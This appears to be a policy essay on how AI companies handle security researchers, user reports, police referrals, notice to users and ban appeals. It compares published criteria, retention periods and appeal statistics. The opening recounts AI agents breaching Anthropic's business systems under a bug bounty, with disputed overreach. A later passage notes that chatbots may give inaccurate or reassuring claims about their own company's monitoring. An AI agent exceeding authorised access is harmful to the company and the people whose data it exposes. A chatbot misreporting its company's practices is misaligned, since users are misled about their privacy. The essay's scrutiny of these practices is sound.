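In October 2026, a dispute over an intrusion at Anthropic showed that even conventional rules leave a lot of room for disagreement. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, was founded by people who had worked for the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team. It set AI agents to work under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and in less than 12 hours they found a way in through other companies' business software, as Fadilpašić (2026) also reported in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached salary details, meeting records and internal messages about advanced models.

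*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on the *Washington Post*, gives the fullest account of the two positions. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached users' conversations with Claude or the model itself. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the bounty rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, as good practice requires.

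Both companies seem to accept that a tester should look at no more data than it takes to prove the flaw, but they disagree about how much that was. One salary record would show that the personnel system was open, so it is fair to ask why Cathedral needed more. But the agents reached several systems, and Cathedral may have needed separate proof for each. Outsiders can't settle this without the logs. Each company also benefits if its version is believed, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic has a reputation to defend.

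Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. He may well be right, even if Cathedral broke the rules. A company shouldn't be able to dismiss a good finding by criticising the tester, but the finding doesn't excuse any rules the tester broke to get it.

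Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cutting off access was right, because staff who see an intruder reading salary records can't wait to find out whether the intruder means well. Good faith can be judged afterwards, and it is a bad idea to leave that judgment to the company whose systems failed. In 2024 Anthropic's policy gave it "final and sole discretion" over who had acted in good faith, according to Longpre and colleagues, who considered removing such clauses the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. An independent reviewer with access to the logs could have told the public whether Cathedral kept to the rules. Without one, other researchers may conclude that a company can accuse them of misconduct even when they find a real flaw, although nothing yet shows that the dispute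 has deterred anyone.

### Ordinary users who report abuse or harmful answers

Most people who come across a problem aren't testers. Even in the NTIA survey, 17% of respondents described themselves as accidental finders. A chatbot user might get an answer that encourages self-harm, or see a fake sexual image that a classmate made with an AI tool. Whether she reports it probably depends less on the risk of a lawsuit than on whether she can find the report button and thinks someone will read her report.

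The best evidence comes from social media, where researchers call a user's report a flag. In May 2024, Shim and Jhaver had 2,936 American adults choose one of seven offensive or fraudulent posts and report it through an imitation of a platform's reporting form (*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, 2024). Each participant received one of 54 versions of the form at random. The versions differed in how users classified the problem, whether the form showed the platform's rules, whether it had a comment box, and whether it said that a human or a machine would review the report. Participants then rated the consistency, transparency and voice of the process, three aspects of fairness, from 1 to 7.

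Showing detailed rules raised the rating for transparency from 5.15 to 5.44. A comment box raised the rating for voice from 4.94 to 5.67, about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for such a simple feature. It also made reporting feel slightly more demanding. Telling people whether a human or a machine would review the report did not detectably change any of the ratings.

But none of these features made people more likely to say that they would report a post in future, though the experiment was big enough to detect a modest change. For the comment box, the published statistics imply an increase of about 0.06 points on the seven-point scale, and an increase of more than 0.2 is unlikely. This result fits poorly with the theory that fair treatment leads to cooperation. It is better evidence in one respect than most of the police surveys, because Shim and Jhaver varied the procedure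 themselves.

It doesn't refute the theory, however. Everyone in the experiment had to report a post, so it couldn't show what makes people report one they would otherwise scroll past. Nobody found out what happened to their report either. When Shim and Jhaver asked for suggestions, the most common theme, at 29% of the coded comments, was that platforms should review reports promptly and tell people the outcome. Security researchers want much the same. Providers might get more reports if they told people what they had done about earlier ones, but this experiment didn't test that.

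Reporting a chatbot also differs from reporting a stranger's post because users have to reveal their own side of the conversation. A user who reports that a chatbot encouraged her to hurt herself has to show staff a conversation about hurting herself, and someone who reports that it gave him dangerous instructions has to reveal that he asked for them. If they know that the same company bans users and refers some to the police, they have a reason not to report. Crime victims in Dallas who feared deportation were in a similar position. The evidence that the risk of a ban or referral stops chatbot users from reporting is indirect. A provider could reduce that risk by promising not to use a report of a harmful answer against the person who sends it, except in an emergency.

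Some reports about other people are malicious. About 12% of the comments in Shim and Jhaver's study were requests for platforms to prevent abuse of the reporting system or protect the people who use it. On social media, a false report might get somebody's post removed. If an AI company treated a user's report as grounds for a police referral, an angry former partner could use fake screenshots to have police sent to somebody's home. The company can at least compare the screenshots with its own record of the conversation, which is one of the few cases in which storing people's chats protects them.

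## Telling users what is monitored and when they have been reported

AI companies can tell users about monitoring before they type anything, after acting on a conversation, or through public statistics. From advance notice, users can learn what the company looks for and what may lead to a ban or a police report. With notice afterwards, a user learns what happened to her conversation and can object to a mistake. Statistics can help outsiders judge whether the company reports the right people, without identifying anyone. A company that does one of these well may still do another badly. OpenAI has explained its procedure more fully than its competitors, but it has not promised to tell users when it reports them to the police, and its statistics page has no count of referrals.

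### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues, whose five stages of monitoring appeared earlier, conducted the most detailed study of advance notice. They asked what conditions would justify sending a private conversation to the police when the police haven't requested it, then checked whether companies' public documents contain those conditions. They start from the principle that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They present this principle as a moral choice and don't claim that users already expect it.

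| Criterion | Question | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it clear which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | Does a human decide, based on facts in the conversation and on factors the company has published? | Required |
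| 5. Recipient | Do the police receive only cases of risk to others, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| 6. Minimal information | Does the company disclose what types of information it passes on, and pass on only what is necessary? | Required |
| 7. Later use | Does the state separately control the use of the conversation to punish its writer? | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedures in advance? | Required |
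| | Does it tell the user about the referral once the risk has passed? | Recommended |

A referral that fails a required condition is unjustified. One that fails a presumptive condition can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. Failing a recommended condition leaves the user with less protection but doesn't make the referral wrong.

Cheon and colleagues decided how strong each condition should be by comparing three sets of American rules that let people break confidentiality to prevent harm: the health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, which covers email and similar services, and California's rules for psychotherapists. They classed severity as required because all three call for serious harm, and an identifiable victim as presumptive because only the Californian rules call for one.

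The researchers departed from all three sets of rules on two points. All three demand urgency in some form, but the researchers made imminence presumptive because a strict rule would miss somebody who had bought a gun for an attack but not yet chosen a date. They also required human review, which none of the three sets demands. Both choices seem sensible, but "required" here doesn't mean that any law obliges AI companies to comply.

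Cheon and colleagues also apply the criteria to difficult cases. If a user writes in anger that he wants to kill people, with no sign of a weapon or a plan, the company should at most point him to counselling. If he writes that he will stab a particular person tonight with a knife he has, it should tell the police. Somebody who has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't set a date or place falls under the exception, provided a reviewer confirms that he intends the attack and could realistically carry it out. If a user threatens to kill his family and then himself, the company should assess the two risks separately and send the police only what concerns the family.

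These criteria are stricter than OpenAI's current ones. If the Tumbler Ridge user described only scenarios of gun violence, as The Canadian Press reported, the criteria would probably not have justified a referral in June 2025. Choosing them means accepting that some cases like hers would be missed.

The seventh criterion is a task for legislators. US law already restricts the use of a patient's addiction treatment records against them in criminal proceedings without a court order or their consent. Cheon and colleagues suggest a similar rule for chatbots that would require a judge to review the case before the state could punish a user for the conversation itself. The police could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

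### What six companies tell users in advance

In October 2026, the researchers collected privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and similar documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 of them. Three of the researchers independently answered eight questions about each company, covering the first six criteria and the two kinds of notice. When the three disagreed, they used the majority answer.

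All three gave the same answer in 41 of the 48 cases (85%), but some of the questions were easy. For example, no company promises notice after a referral, so all six answers to that question were the same. The three agreed completely on five of the eight questions, but in only 11 of 18 cases on the remaining questions (severity, minimal information and advance notice). The findings on those subjects are therefore less certain than readers might assume from the overall figure.

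| Company | What can lead to a referral or disclosure | What users can learn in advance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The criteria and the steps from detection to referral, including human review |
| Meta | Seven broad situations, including emergencies, fraud and threats to its property | The situations, and that detection can lead to contact with the police |
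| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | The situations only |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | The situations only |
| Google | Danger to the company, its users or the public, including to their rights and property | The purpose only |
| xAI | Threats to rights and property or to anyone's personal safety | The purpose only |

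OpenAI informs its users best, but even they can't learn which facts decide a referral. "Imminent and credible" describes a degree of risk, but not what a reviewer has to find in the conversation. No company requires an identifiable target.

OpenAI is also the only one of the six to exclude self-harm from police referrals. It did so in August 2025, and the researchers assumed this still applied because the company's later notice didn't change it. The other five leave open whether they might send a suicidal user's conversation to the police, which is a serious gap for someone already afraid of a visit from officers.

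A company with vague documents may still review cases carefully. Anthropic doesn't promise in its documents that a human will decide whether to report a user, but according to the arrest report in the Florida case, its reviewers read the user's messages before the company contacted the police. OpenAI's documents are clearer, but that isn't evidence that its referrals are more accurate. Users can still rely only on what a company has promised, because reviewers who are careful this year may have less time next year.

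### When a company's documents conflict

In its April 2026 safety notice, OpenAI says that it tells the police about imminent and credible risks to other people. Its US privacy policy, updated in September, is much broader. There it reserves the right to share personal data with government authorities to protect its rights or property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that somebody has broken its terms. A user who read only the privacy policy could reasonably think that OpenAI might report her for breaking any of its rules, even if she posed no risk to anyone.

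None of the companies, including OpenAI, explains which document takes precedence. Cheon and colleagues decided that a provision specifically about referrals should override a general one. On that reading, OpenAI limits referrals to imminent violence against others, and Microsoft limits how much information it passes on. If the general provisions take precedence, no company sets either limit.

The researchers adopted this rule only after their first round of answers, in which all three had read OpenAI's broad clause as the real scope of its referrals. They then answered seven of the 48 questions again under the new rule, and OpenAI's results improved. They disclose this, and the rule is sensible, since lawyers often let a specific provision override a general one. But lawyers also often let a later provision override an earlier one, and OpenAI's privacy policy is later than its safety notice.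 OpenAI's good result therefore depends heavily on the researchers' decision to let the specific provision prevail, which OpenAI itself has not made.

As Cheon and colleagues suggest, the companies could fix this by adding a sentence to the broad clause stating that referrals of conversations follow the criteria in the safety notice. A company may need a broad clause to deal with fraud, attacks on its own systems, or dangers it can't foresee, but those needs don't justify keeping the same freedom over private conversations if it has already announced narrower criteria for them. The extra sentence would barely restrict OpenAI if it follows its safety notice in practice, and users ought to know if it doesn't.

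Companies can explain their reporting in detail when they want to. When OpenAI introduced alerts to a trusted contact in May 2026, it explained that ChatGPT tells the user such an alert is possible, that trained people review every case, with a target of less than an hour, and that the contact doesn't receive a transcript. No similar explanation exists for referrals, although a referral can do the user much more harm.

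### Who reads conversations and how long companies keep them

Few users will ever be reported, but reviewers may read the conversations of many more. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis found that companies rarely specify when a particular conversation goes to a reviewer, and that users typically can't find out whether theirs did.

Providers may keep a conversation after the user deletes it. As of February 2026, Google could keep a Gemini conversation for up to three years after a reviewer had read it, even if the user had deleted it. Anthropic removed deleted conversations within 30 days but could keep flagged ones for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. The scores don't contain the conversation, but they show that it was flagged. Christakis found no separate retention period for reviewed conversations in the documents of OpenAI,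 xAI or DeepSeek.

Google and Anthropic disconnect conversations from users' accounts before review. This reduces the risk that a reviewer will recognise somebody, though people also type names and other identifying details. Companies can't do this for all misuse monitoring, because they can't ban or report a user they can't identify.

Google's warning to Gemini users is the clearest of the five. It tells them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The warning is honest but of little use to a suicidal person who has nobody else to talk to. Christakis also points out that European data protection authorities don't let companies shift their legal responsibilities onto users by warning them to be careful.

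He recommends that companies notify users when a conversation goes to a reviewer, where feasible, or give them a log of the kinds of access to their data. A log would work well for reviews unrelated to misuse. If the company gave immediate notice about a flagged conversation, an attacker would learn which message had set off the classifier, so the company would have to wait until it had closed the case. Even then, notifying users might reduce their candour more than the reviews did. In the earlier base-rate example, the software wrongly flagged about 1.2 million harmless users, who would all learn that a stranger had read their conversation.

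Users may also ask the chatbot itself. Christakis asked all five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. Each answer began by calling the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as using a private mode or leaving out the most original details. Chatbots can also invent facts about their own company's practices. A company that wants to give honest notice should therefore check what its chatbot tells users who ask whether anyone reads their conversations.

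### Notice after a referral

None of the six companies promises to tell users that it has reported them to the police. Cheon and colleagues found that all of them except xAI do have a policy of telling users when a government requests their data. Google and Meta also promise to notify users later if an emergency prevented them from doing so at the time.

A user may therefore learn that the police obtained her conversation with a warrant but not that the company volunteered it. Notice is more important when the company volunteers the conversation, because no judge has checked that decision and the user has more reason to want a chance to object.

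People the police arrest will usually find out that they were reported, even if the provider doesn't tell them. Notice would matter most to people the police looked into and dismissed, perhaps without contacting them. They may not know that the police have a copy of their conversation, so they can't explain that it was, for example, part of a novel.

Even so, notice after a referral is only a recommendation from Cheon and colleagues. None of the rules they compared requires it, although HIPAA lets patients ask for a list of disclosures, including those made to prevent a serious threat. Under the recommendation, companies could delay or omit notice if it would obstruct an investigation, increase the danger or breach legal confidentiality, as long as they recorded their reasons.

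The main practical difficulty is knowing when the danger has passed, since the police may never tell the company what they found. It could help to set a fixed period, such as notifying the user after six months unless the police gave a reason to wait. Some cases would still need an exception. A man who learns that his messages about his wife reached the police might retaliate against her, even months later. But OpenAI made only a little over 200 referrals in three months, so its staff could easily consider each case individually.

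### Whether precise rules help dangerous users

People who plan violence can also read a company's reporting rules and use them to avoid being reported. If a company announced that it reports users who name a target and mention a weapon, an attacker could ask about the weapon and never mention the target. He would not know what to leave out if the company described its threshold only vaguely.

Cheon and colleagues argue that companies should publish which facts decide a referral and the conditions for any exception, but not the detection algorithm. Tax authorities do something similar. People can look up what income they must declare, but not exactly how officials choose which returns to audit.

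This answer is convincing for most of what Cheon and colleagues want companies to publish. Anyone can guess that a named victim and a newly bought gun will worry a reviewer, so an attacker learns little from reading it, while someone with unwanted violent thoughts may learn a great deal from reading that such thoughts alone don't lead to a report. The answer is less convincing for detection methods, because an attacker who knew the score at which a classifier flags a message, or the terms on a blocklist, could reword his questions until they got through.

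A strict rule is still easier to evade than a flexible one. If a company promised never to report anyone without an identifiable target, an attacker could avoid being reported by not naming the target. The exception for concrete preparations makes this harder, because he can't get help with his preparations while hiding them. OpenAI's current criteria are even harder to evade, since staff can refer users who have not discussed a target, means or timing. But that flexibility makes it difficult for harmless users to know whether they could be reported.

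Most users don't read a company's policies, but someone planning an attack has good reason to. A company that explained its threshold only in a policy document might therefore inform the attacker and fail to reassure anyone else. A short explanation in the chat, when a user first mentions violent thoughts, would be more likely to reach the people it could help.

### Whether honest notice makes users say less

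Cheon and colleagues argue that uncertainty about referrals may silence people who need help, and that clear criteria could reduce this effect. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from government surveillance. This evidence includes the studies of Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leak and a 2017 survey by Penney, in which most respondents said they would search more carefully if they knew the government was monitoring them.

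That evidence arguably supports the opposite conclusion. People in those studies became more cautious, or expected to, when they learned about surveillance. Nobody had tested whether clearer rules would have reassured them. If chatbot users react the same way, telling them honestly about monitoring could make them disclose less, at least if they had never thought about it before.

The 1997 trial with Californian students is more encouraging. More of them were willing to return to a doctor who promised confidentiality with exceptions than to one who didn't mention confidentiality, though the difference could be due to chance. An AI company that doesn't mention monitoring in the chat is more like the silent doctor than the one who promised complete confidentiality, so it may lose little by telling users about the monitoring. But the students most likely to fall under an exception could have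 reacted very differently from the rest, and users with violent thoughts could also react very differently from other users.

Telling users what is monitored could also make some more open and others more guarded. Suppose that, of 100 people with something sensitive to discuss, 20 wrongly believe that mentioning any dark thought leads to a police report, and ten of those stay silent. Another 60 have never considered who might read their messages. If clear notice persuaded five of the silent people to speak but made six of the unaware people hold back, total disclosure would hardly change. This could still be an improvement if the five needed help and the six left out only their surnames. It could do serious harm if the six held back from seeking help they needed and the five added only minor details.

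Two studies give little reason to expect a large gain in trust from transparency alone. In Shim and Jhaver's experiment, detailed rules made a reporting form seem slightly more transparent but didn't make people more willing to report. In Tran and colleagues' survey, respondents found secret sharing only a little less appropriate than sharing with consent. Neither study concerned reports to the police, where users have much more at stake.

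A company's promises probably matter more than how clearly it explains them. The digital rights group EFF argues that without privacy protections, users would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. It wants the government to need a warrant for chat logs. Telling users about monitoring can't replace such protections, since a clear statement that staff may report almost anything wouldn't reassure them.

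Keeping quiet about monitoring and reports isn't a good alternative, even if telling users makes some of them more guarded. Users would stay candid only until they found out, and many would find out from a news story about an arrest. Such a story is a poor guide to the risk of being reported, because it leaves out the far larger number of alarming conversations that nobody reported.

### OpenAI's Community Safety Report

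OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other dangers, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data to support these findings".

OpenAI has not said which data it considers relevant. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or the number of conversations that ChatGPT ends automatically. The last figure will soon matter more because, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Those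 users could easily include people with unwanted violent thoughts.

OpenAI's reports on government requests are already more useful, because they show how often the company disclosed data and how many accounts this affected. The company could also report how many cases its staff investigated, how many they referred and how many accounts were involved, for both past and present referrals.

The most important figure is the share of referrals that turned out to be mistaken. To calculate it, OpenAI would need to ask the police what they found, and they won't always answer. Suppose the police reported back on 120 of 200 referrals and had found no credible threat in 60 of them. The mistaken share of all 200 could then be anywhere from 30%, if all of the other 80 involved a threat, to 70%, if none did. Even that wide range is much more informative than the total number of referrals alone. An arrest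 shouldn't automatically count as a correct referral, since the police also arrest people who turn out to be harmless.

Missed cases are harder to count. OpenAI could ask outside experts to check a random sample of the flags that its reviewers had dismissed. If they checked 3,000 and found none that staff should have referred, the true rate of such mistakes would probably be below 0.1% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the sample size). With a million dismissed flags, that could still mean up to 1,000 missed cases. The experts would also see only the text that the reviewers saw, so they would be better at spotting careless decisions than at spotting users who had hidden their intentions.

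The number of bans OpenAI reversed would mean little without the number of appeals. If it banned 1,000 users, 40 appealed and 20 got their accounts back, OpenAI could truthfully report either that it had reversed 2% of its bans or that half of the appeals had succeeded. The 2% figure would make the system look accurate, even though the 50% success rate would suggest that many of the 960 users who never appealed might have won.

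## Explaining enforcement decisions and hearing appeals

People who lose a ChatGPT or Claude account will notice, and they can appeal. Research on whether explanations and fair hearings keep punished users cooperative comes mainly from social media, where companies have been punishing rule-breakers for much longer. The results are fairly encouraging about explanations and less so about appeals.

### Explanations and later rule-breaking

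Reddit's volunteer moderators often remove posts without giving a reason. In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for companies that ban too many people to write to each one individually. In a separate survey of 907 users whose posts had been removed, Jhaver and other colleagues found that those who got an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair.

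However, moderators chose which removals to explain, and they may have made more effort with users who seemed likely to learn from an explanation. A regression can adjust for users' past records, but it can't adjust for the moderators' impressions of them.

Tyler and his co-authors applied procedural justice research to Facebook in a 2021 study. They asked users whose posts Facebook had taken down how fairly the company had treated them, and compared the answers with those users' later violations. Users who felt fairly treated broke the rules less often afterwards. Actual conduct is better evidence than the stated intentions in Tyler's police surveys, but here too, users' existing respect for the rules may explain both their answers and their behaviour.

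Both studies followed people who kept their accounts, so they are more relevant to warnings than to bans. They also measured obedience, which isn't always what an AI company should want. Reddit moderators want a user who learns why a post broke the rules to stop writing such posts. A ChatGPT user warned after describing violent thoughts may also stop, and the company would count that as an improvement even if he still has the thoughts and now tells nobody.

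### Who decides and who wins

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions about controversial posts. The researchers randomly varied whether the post stayed up and who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions about the process, such as whether it was trustworthy and impartial, and their combined answers gave a legitimacy score from 5 to 25.

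The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. Its 1-point lead over the contractor could be due to chance. Whether people agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each step up the agreement scale added about 1.9 points, about as much as replacing the algorithm with the expert panel. Strong opponents and strong supporters of a decision are several steps apart on that scale.

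This fits poorly with Tyler's view that people care more about how an authority treats them than about whether they win. But the participants were bystanders who only read a short description of each process. A banned user has been through the process and almost always disagrees with the result, so it is hard to say whether the process or the result would matter more to them.

About half of participants (51%) named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, while 46% named the contractor as the least impartial. Many distrusted a decision by one person, and 42% said groups can be more trustworthy or impartial. A second reviewer might therefore reassure users more than a promise of "human review" does. OpenAI already has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases of possible violence, but a banned user can't tell whether they reviewed her case.

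Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested different designs for appeals, and none made people see the process as fairer. But as Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod*, participants were appealing hypothetical decisions, and they always lost no matter what they wrote. They may have judged the process correctly, since their appeals couldn't succeed. If so, a company that almost never reverses a ban shouldn't expect to gain much goodwill by improving its appeal form.

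### How an appeal against a chatbot ban could work

Suppose an AI company bans a novelist because her notes for a thriller look like plans for an attack. A fair appeal would go roughly like this:

1. The company tells her which rule it thinks she broke, which conversation it means, whether software or a person made the decision, and how to appeal.
2. She supplies context that the conversation lacks, for example a chapter of the novel.
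3. A reviewer who had no part in the ban reads her explanation and the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies.
4. The company answers by a date that it gave her when she appealed.
5. If she wins, the company restores her account and her saved conversations, removes the violation from her record and refunds her subscription for the lost time.

Telling the user what she is accused of is the first and most important step, because she can't respond otherwise. A company can name the rule and the conversation without revealing the classifier's score or the words that triggered it. In a few cases, such as a fraud ring with hundreds of accounts, even identifying the conversation would reveal too much to the culprits, and the company could reasonably name only the rule.

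Users also overlook reasons they have received. Atreja and colleagues piloted a form for appealing Reddit bans. Of the 34 people who completed it, 11 wrote that they didn't know why the moderators had banned them, although the ban message had given the reason. The researchers then changed the form so that users had to copy out the reason first. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that many users don't know what to say in an appeal. This supports asking specific questions ("Was this fiction?") instead of offering an empty box.

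Ideally, the new reviewer should form a view before seeing the first reviewer's decision, since it is easy to defer to a colleague. But she would still have the same text. The novelist's explanation is often the only new evidence, so an appeal that doesn't let users add context achieves little.

Giving context in an appeal carries a risk for the user. Someone banned for writing about violent thoughts may have to tell the company about a diagnosis or a family quarrel to explain them, and may fear that reviewers will use the explanation to refer him to the police. The company could promise not to make such referrals except in an emergency, as it could for reports of harmful answers.

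A deadline for deciding appeals matters because a ban harms some people more than others. A programmer may lose a week's work, while a mistaken ban of even a few days could be dangerous for somebody whose only emotional support is a chatbot. A fast provisional decision, followed by a slower full review, would suit such cases better than one deadline for everybody.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

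OpenAI warns many users before it bans them. Its European report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings about possible termination. A person has typically reviewed the violations that can lead to a ban, and a person also reviews appeals. In April 2026 the company wrote that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is poor wording because an appeal is supposed to be able to change the outcome. OpenAI's transparency page doesn't give totals for bans, appeals or reversals, but the company reports complaints from EU users in separate data files.

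Users banned by Anthropic must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, according to the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. This makes it harder for strangers to appeal in somebody else's name. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. Consumer users banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data, which is sensible because it keeps them from losing their work while they wait.

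Anthropic also publishes the figures that OpenAI's page lacks. The first row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the last from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The middle row is Anthropic's data as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI services.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
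| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more people, or more willing to admit mistakes. The types of violation may also have changed. The 2026 page mentions violations of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, whereas the 2024 page mentions only the usage policy. If many of the new bans happened because software misidentified the user's country, the successful appeals are weak evidence of how well Anthropic judges conversations. A breakdown by type of violation would settle this.

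Few banned users appeal. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, equal to 5% of bans (Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). In the other periods the share was between 3% and 4%. If the 11 million banned users who didn't appeal in early 2026 had as good a case as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned more than a million of them. The real number is probably much lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal and many banned accounts presumably belong to spammers. Nobody outside the company can say how much lower. Reviewing a random sample of uncontested bans would give a far better estimate than the appeals do.

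The campaign site No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users get only "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes make a company look again. A campaign site naturally collects the worst experiences, but the worry is reasonable because a person banned over a conversation about suicide or violence is unlikely to post it publicly.

Google lets people appeal when it disables a Google account. Gemini uses the same account as Gmail and Google's other services, so a user who loses the account loses far more than access to Gemini. Google would do better to suspend only Gemini when the problem is confined to Gemini.

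### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, gives users some of these rights, although lawmakers wrote it mainly with social media and online marketplaces in mind. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, calls the DSA a form of due process regulation for companies. The duties it imposes depend on the kind of service.

| Kind of service | What the company must provide | Whether a private chatbot conversation fits |
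|---|---|---|
| Hosting service, which stores what users provide | A clear statement of reasons for a ban | Arguably, since the company stores the user's messages |
| Online platform, which also spreads users' content to the public | A complaints system as well, and access to an outside dispute body | Probably not, because nobody else sees the conversation |
| Very large search engine | Risk assessments and independent audits | ChatGPT's search function does |

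A banned user most needs the right to complain. Under Article 20, quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, online platforms must give users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. Platforms can't decide these complaints using software alone. Article 20 probably doesn't cover a private chat, but it is much more likely to cover a custom version of ChatGPT that somebody publishes for others.

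The companies describe the law's scope differently, and neither description binds a court. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA and leaves out data on the rest. OpenAI's report for 2025 includes the ordinary ChatGPT interface and says users can challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20, but does not list them.

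On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The extra duties this brings apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. It is unclear whether the designation also covers the rest of ChatGPT, but they think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

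Even on that broad reading, a banned novelist would benefit only indirectly and would gain no personal right to a hearing. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2022) requires very large search engines to assess their effects on privacy, freedom of expression and mental well-being, and to consider how their moderation systems influence those risks. Auditors must check compliance every year. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. Researchers could request the data outsiders most lack, such as figures on mistaken bans or on how users' conversations change after a warning, though OpenAI might argue that the designation doesn't cover private chats.

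The DSA's outside dispute bodies provide an independent check on platforms' decisions. RTÉ reported that Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, ruled for users in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. About two thirds of those rulings were automatic because the platform hadn't sent the material. When the centre examined the content, it sided with users about half the time. People cared enough to pursue these disputes, so the platforms' overall error rate is surely much lower.

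Appeals Centre Europe covers six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube but no chatbot, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its rulings aren't legally binding, though Courthouse News reported that Meta had carried out about 100 reversals by August of the centre's first full year. A similar body for chatbot bans would have to read highly private conversations, so it should see them only with the user's consent. Husovec partly agrees that users should get stronger procedures when the penalty is heavier, and closing an account is about the heaviest penalty a platform can impose.

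### Appeals in bad faith

Some people who appeal know that they broke the rules. A scammer loses nothing by claiming to be a novelist, and each appeal gives him another chance to fool a reviewer. The number of appeals is also a problem. Anthropic received about 2,200 a day in the first half of 2026. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 370 hours a day, which is 46 people working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. A large AI company can afford that, but a small one with the same share of bad-faith appeals might not read them carefully.

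Atreja and colleagues tested a way to reduce moderators' work on appeals. For four months in 2022, they ran a randomised trial in r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Half of the banned users who appealed went through the ordinary process. A bot asked the others to fill in a form about what they had done, which rule they had broken and how they would behave in future. Moderators saw an appeal from this second group only if the user completed the form, which took a median of just under five minutes.

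| Outcome | Ordinary process | Extra form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Abusive appeals that reached moderators | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that got a reply from a moderator | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the moderators' reading by 70% and spared them most of the abuse, and they still granted nearly as many appeals. Users whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish the form, so it did not discourage people at random.

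However, the trial was too small to show that the form did no harm. The success rate fell from 11.0% to 9.5%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.5. A fall of 5.5 points would mean that half of the deserving users lost their accounts because of the form. Two thirds of the people who wrote civil appeals also gave up. Some may have had weak cases, but Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that others may have struggled with a form in English. Although moderators answered a larger share of the appeals they saw, only 24% of all users sent to the form heard from a human, compared with 60% of the others.

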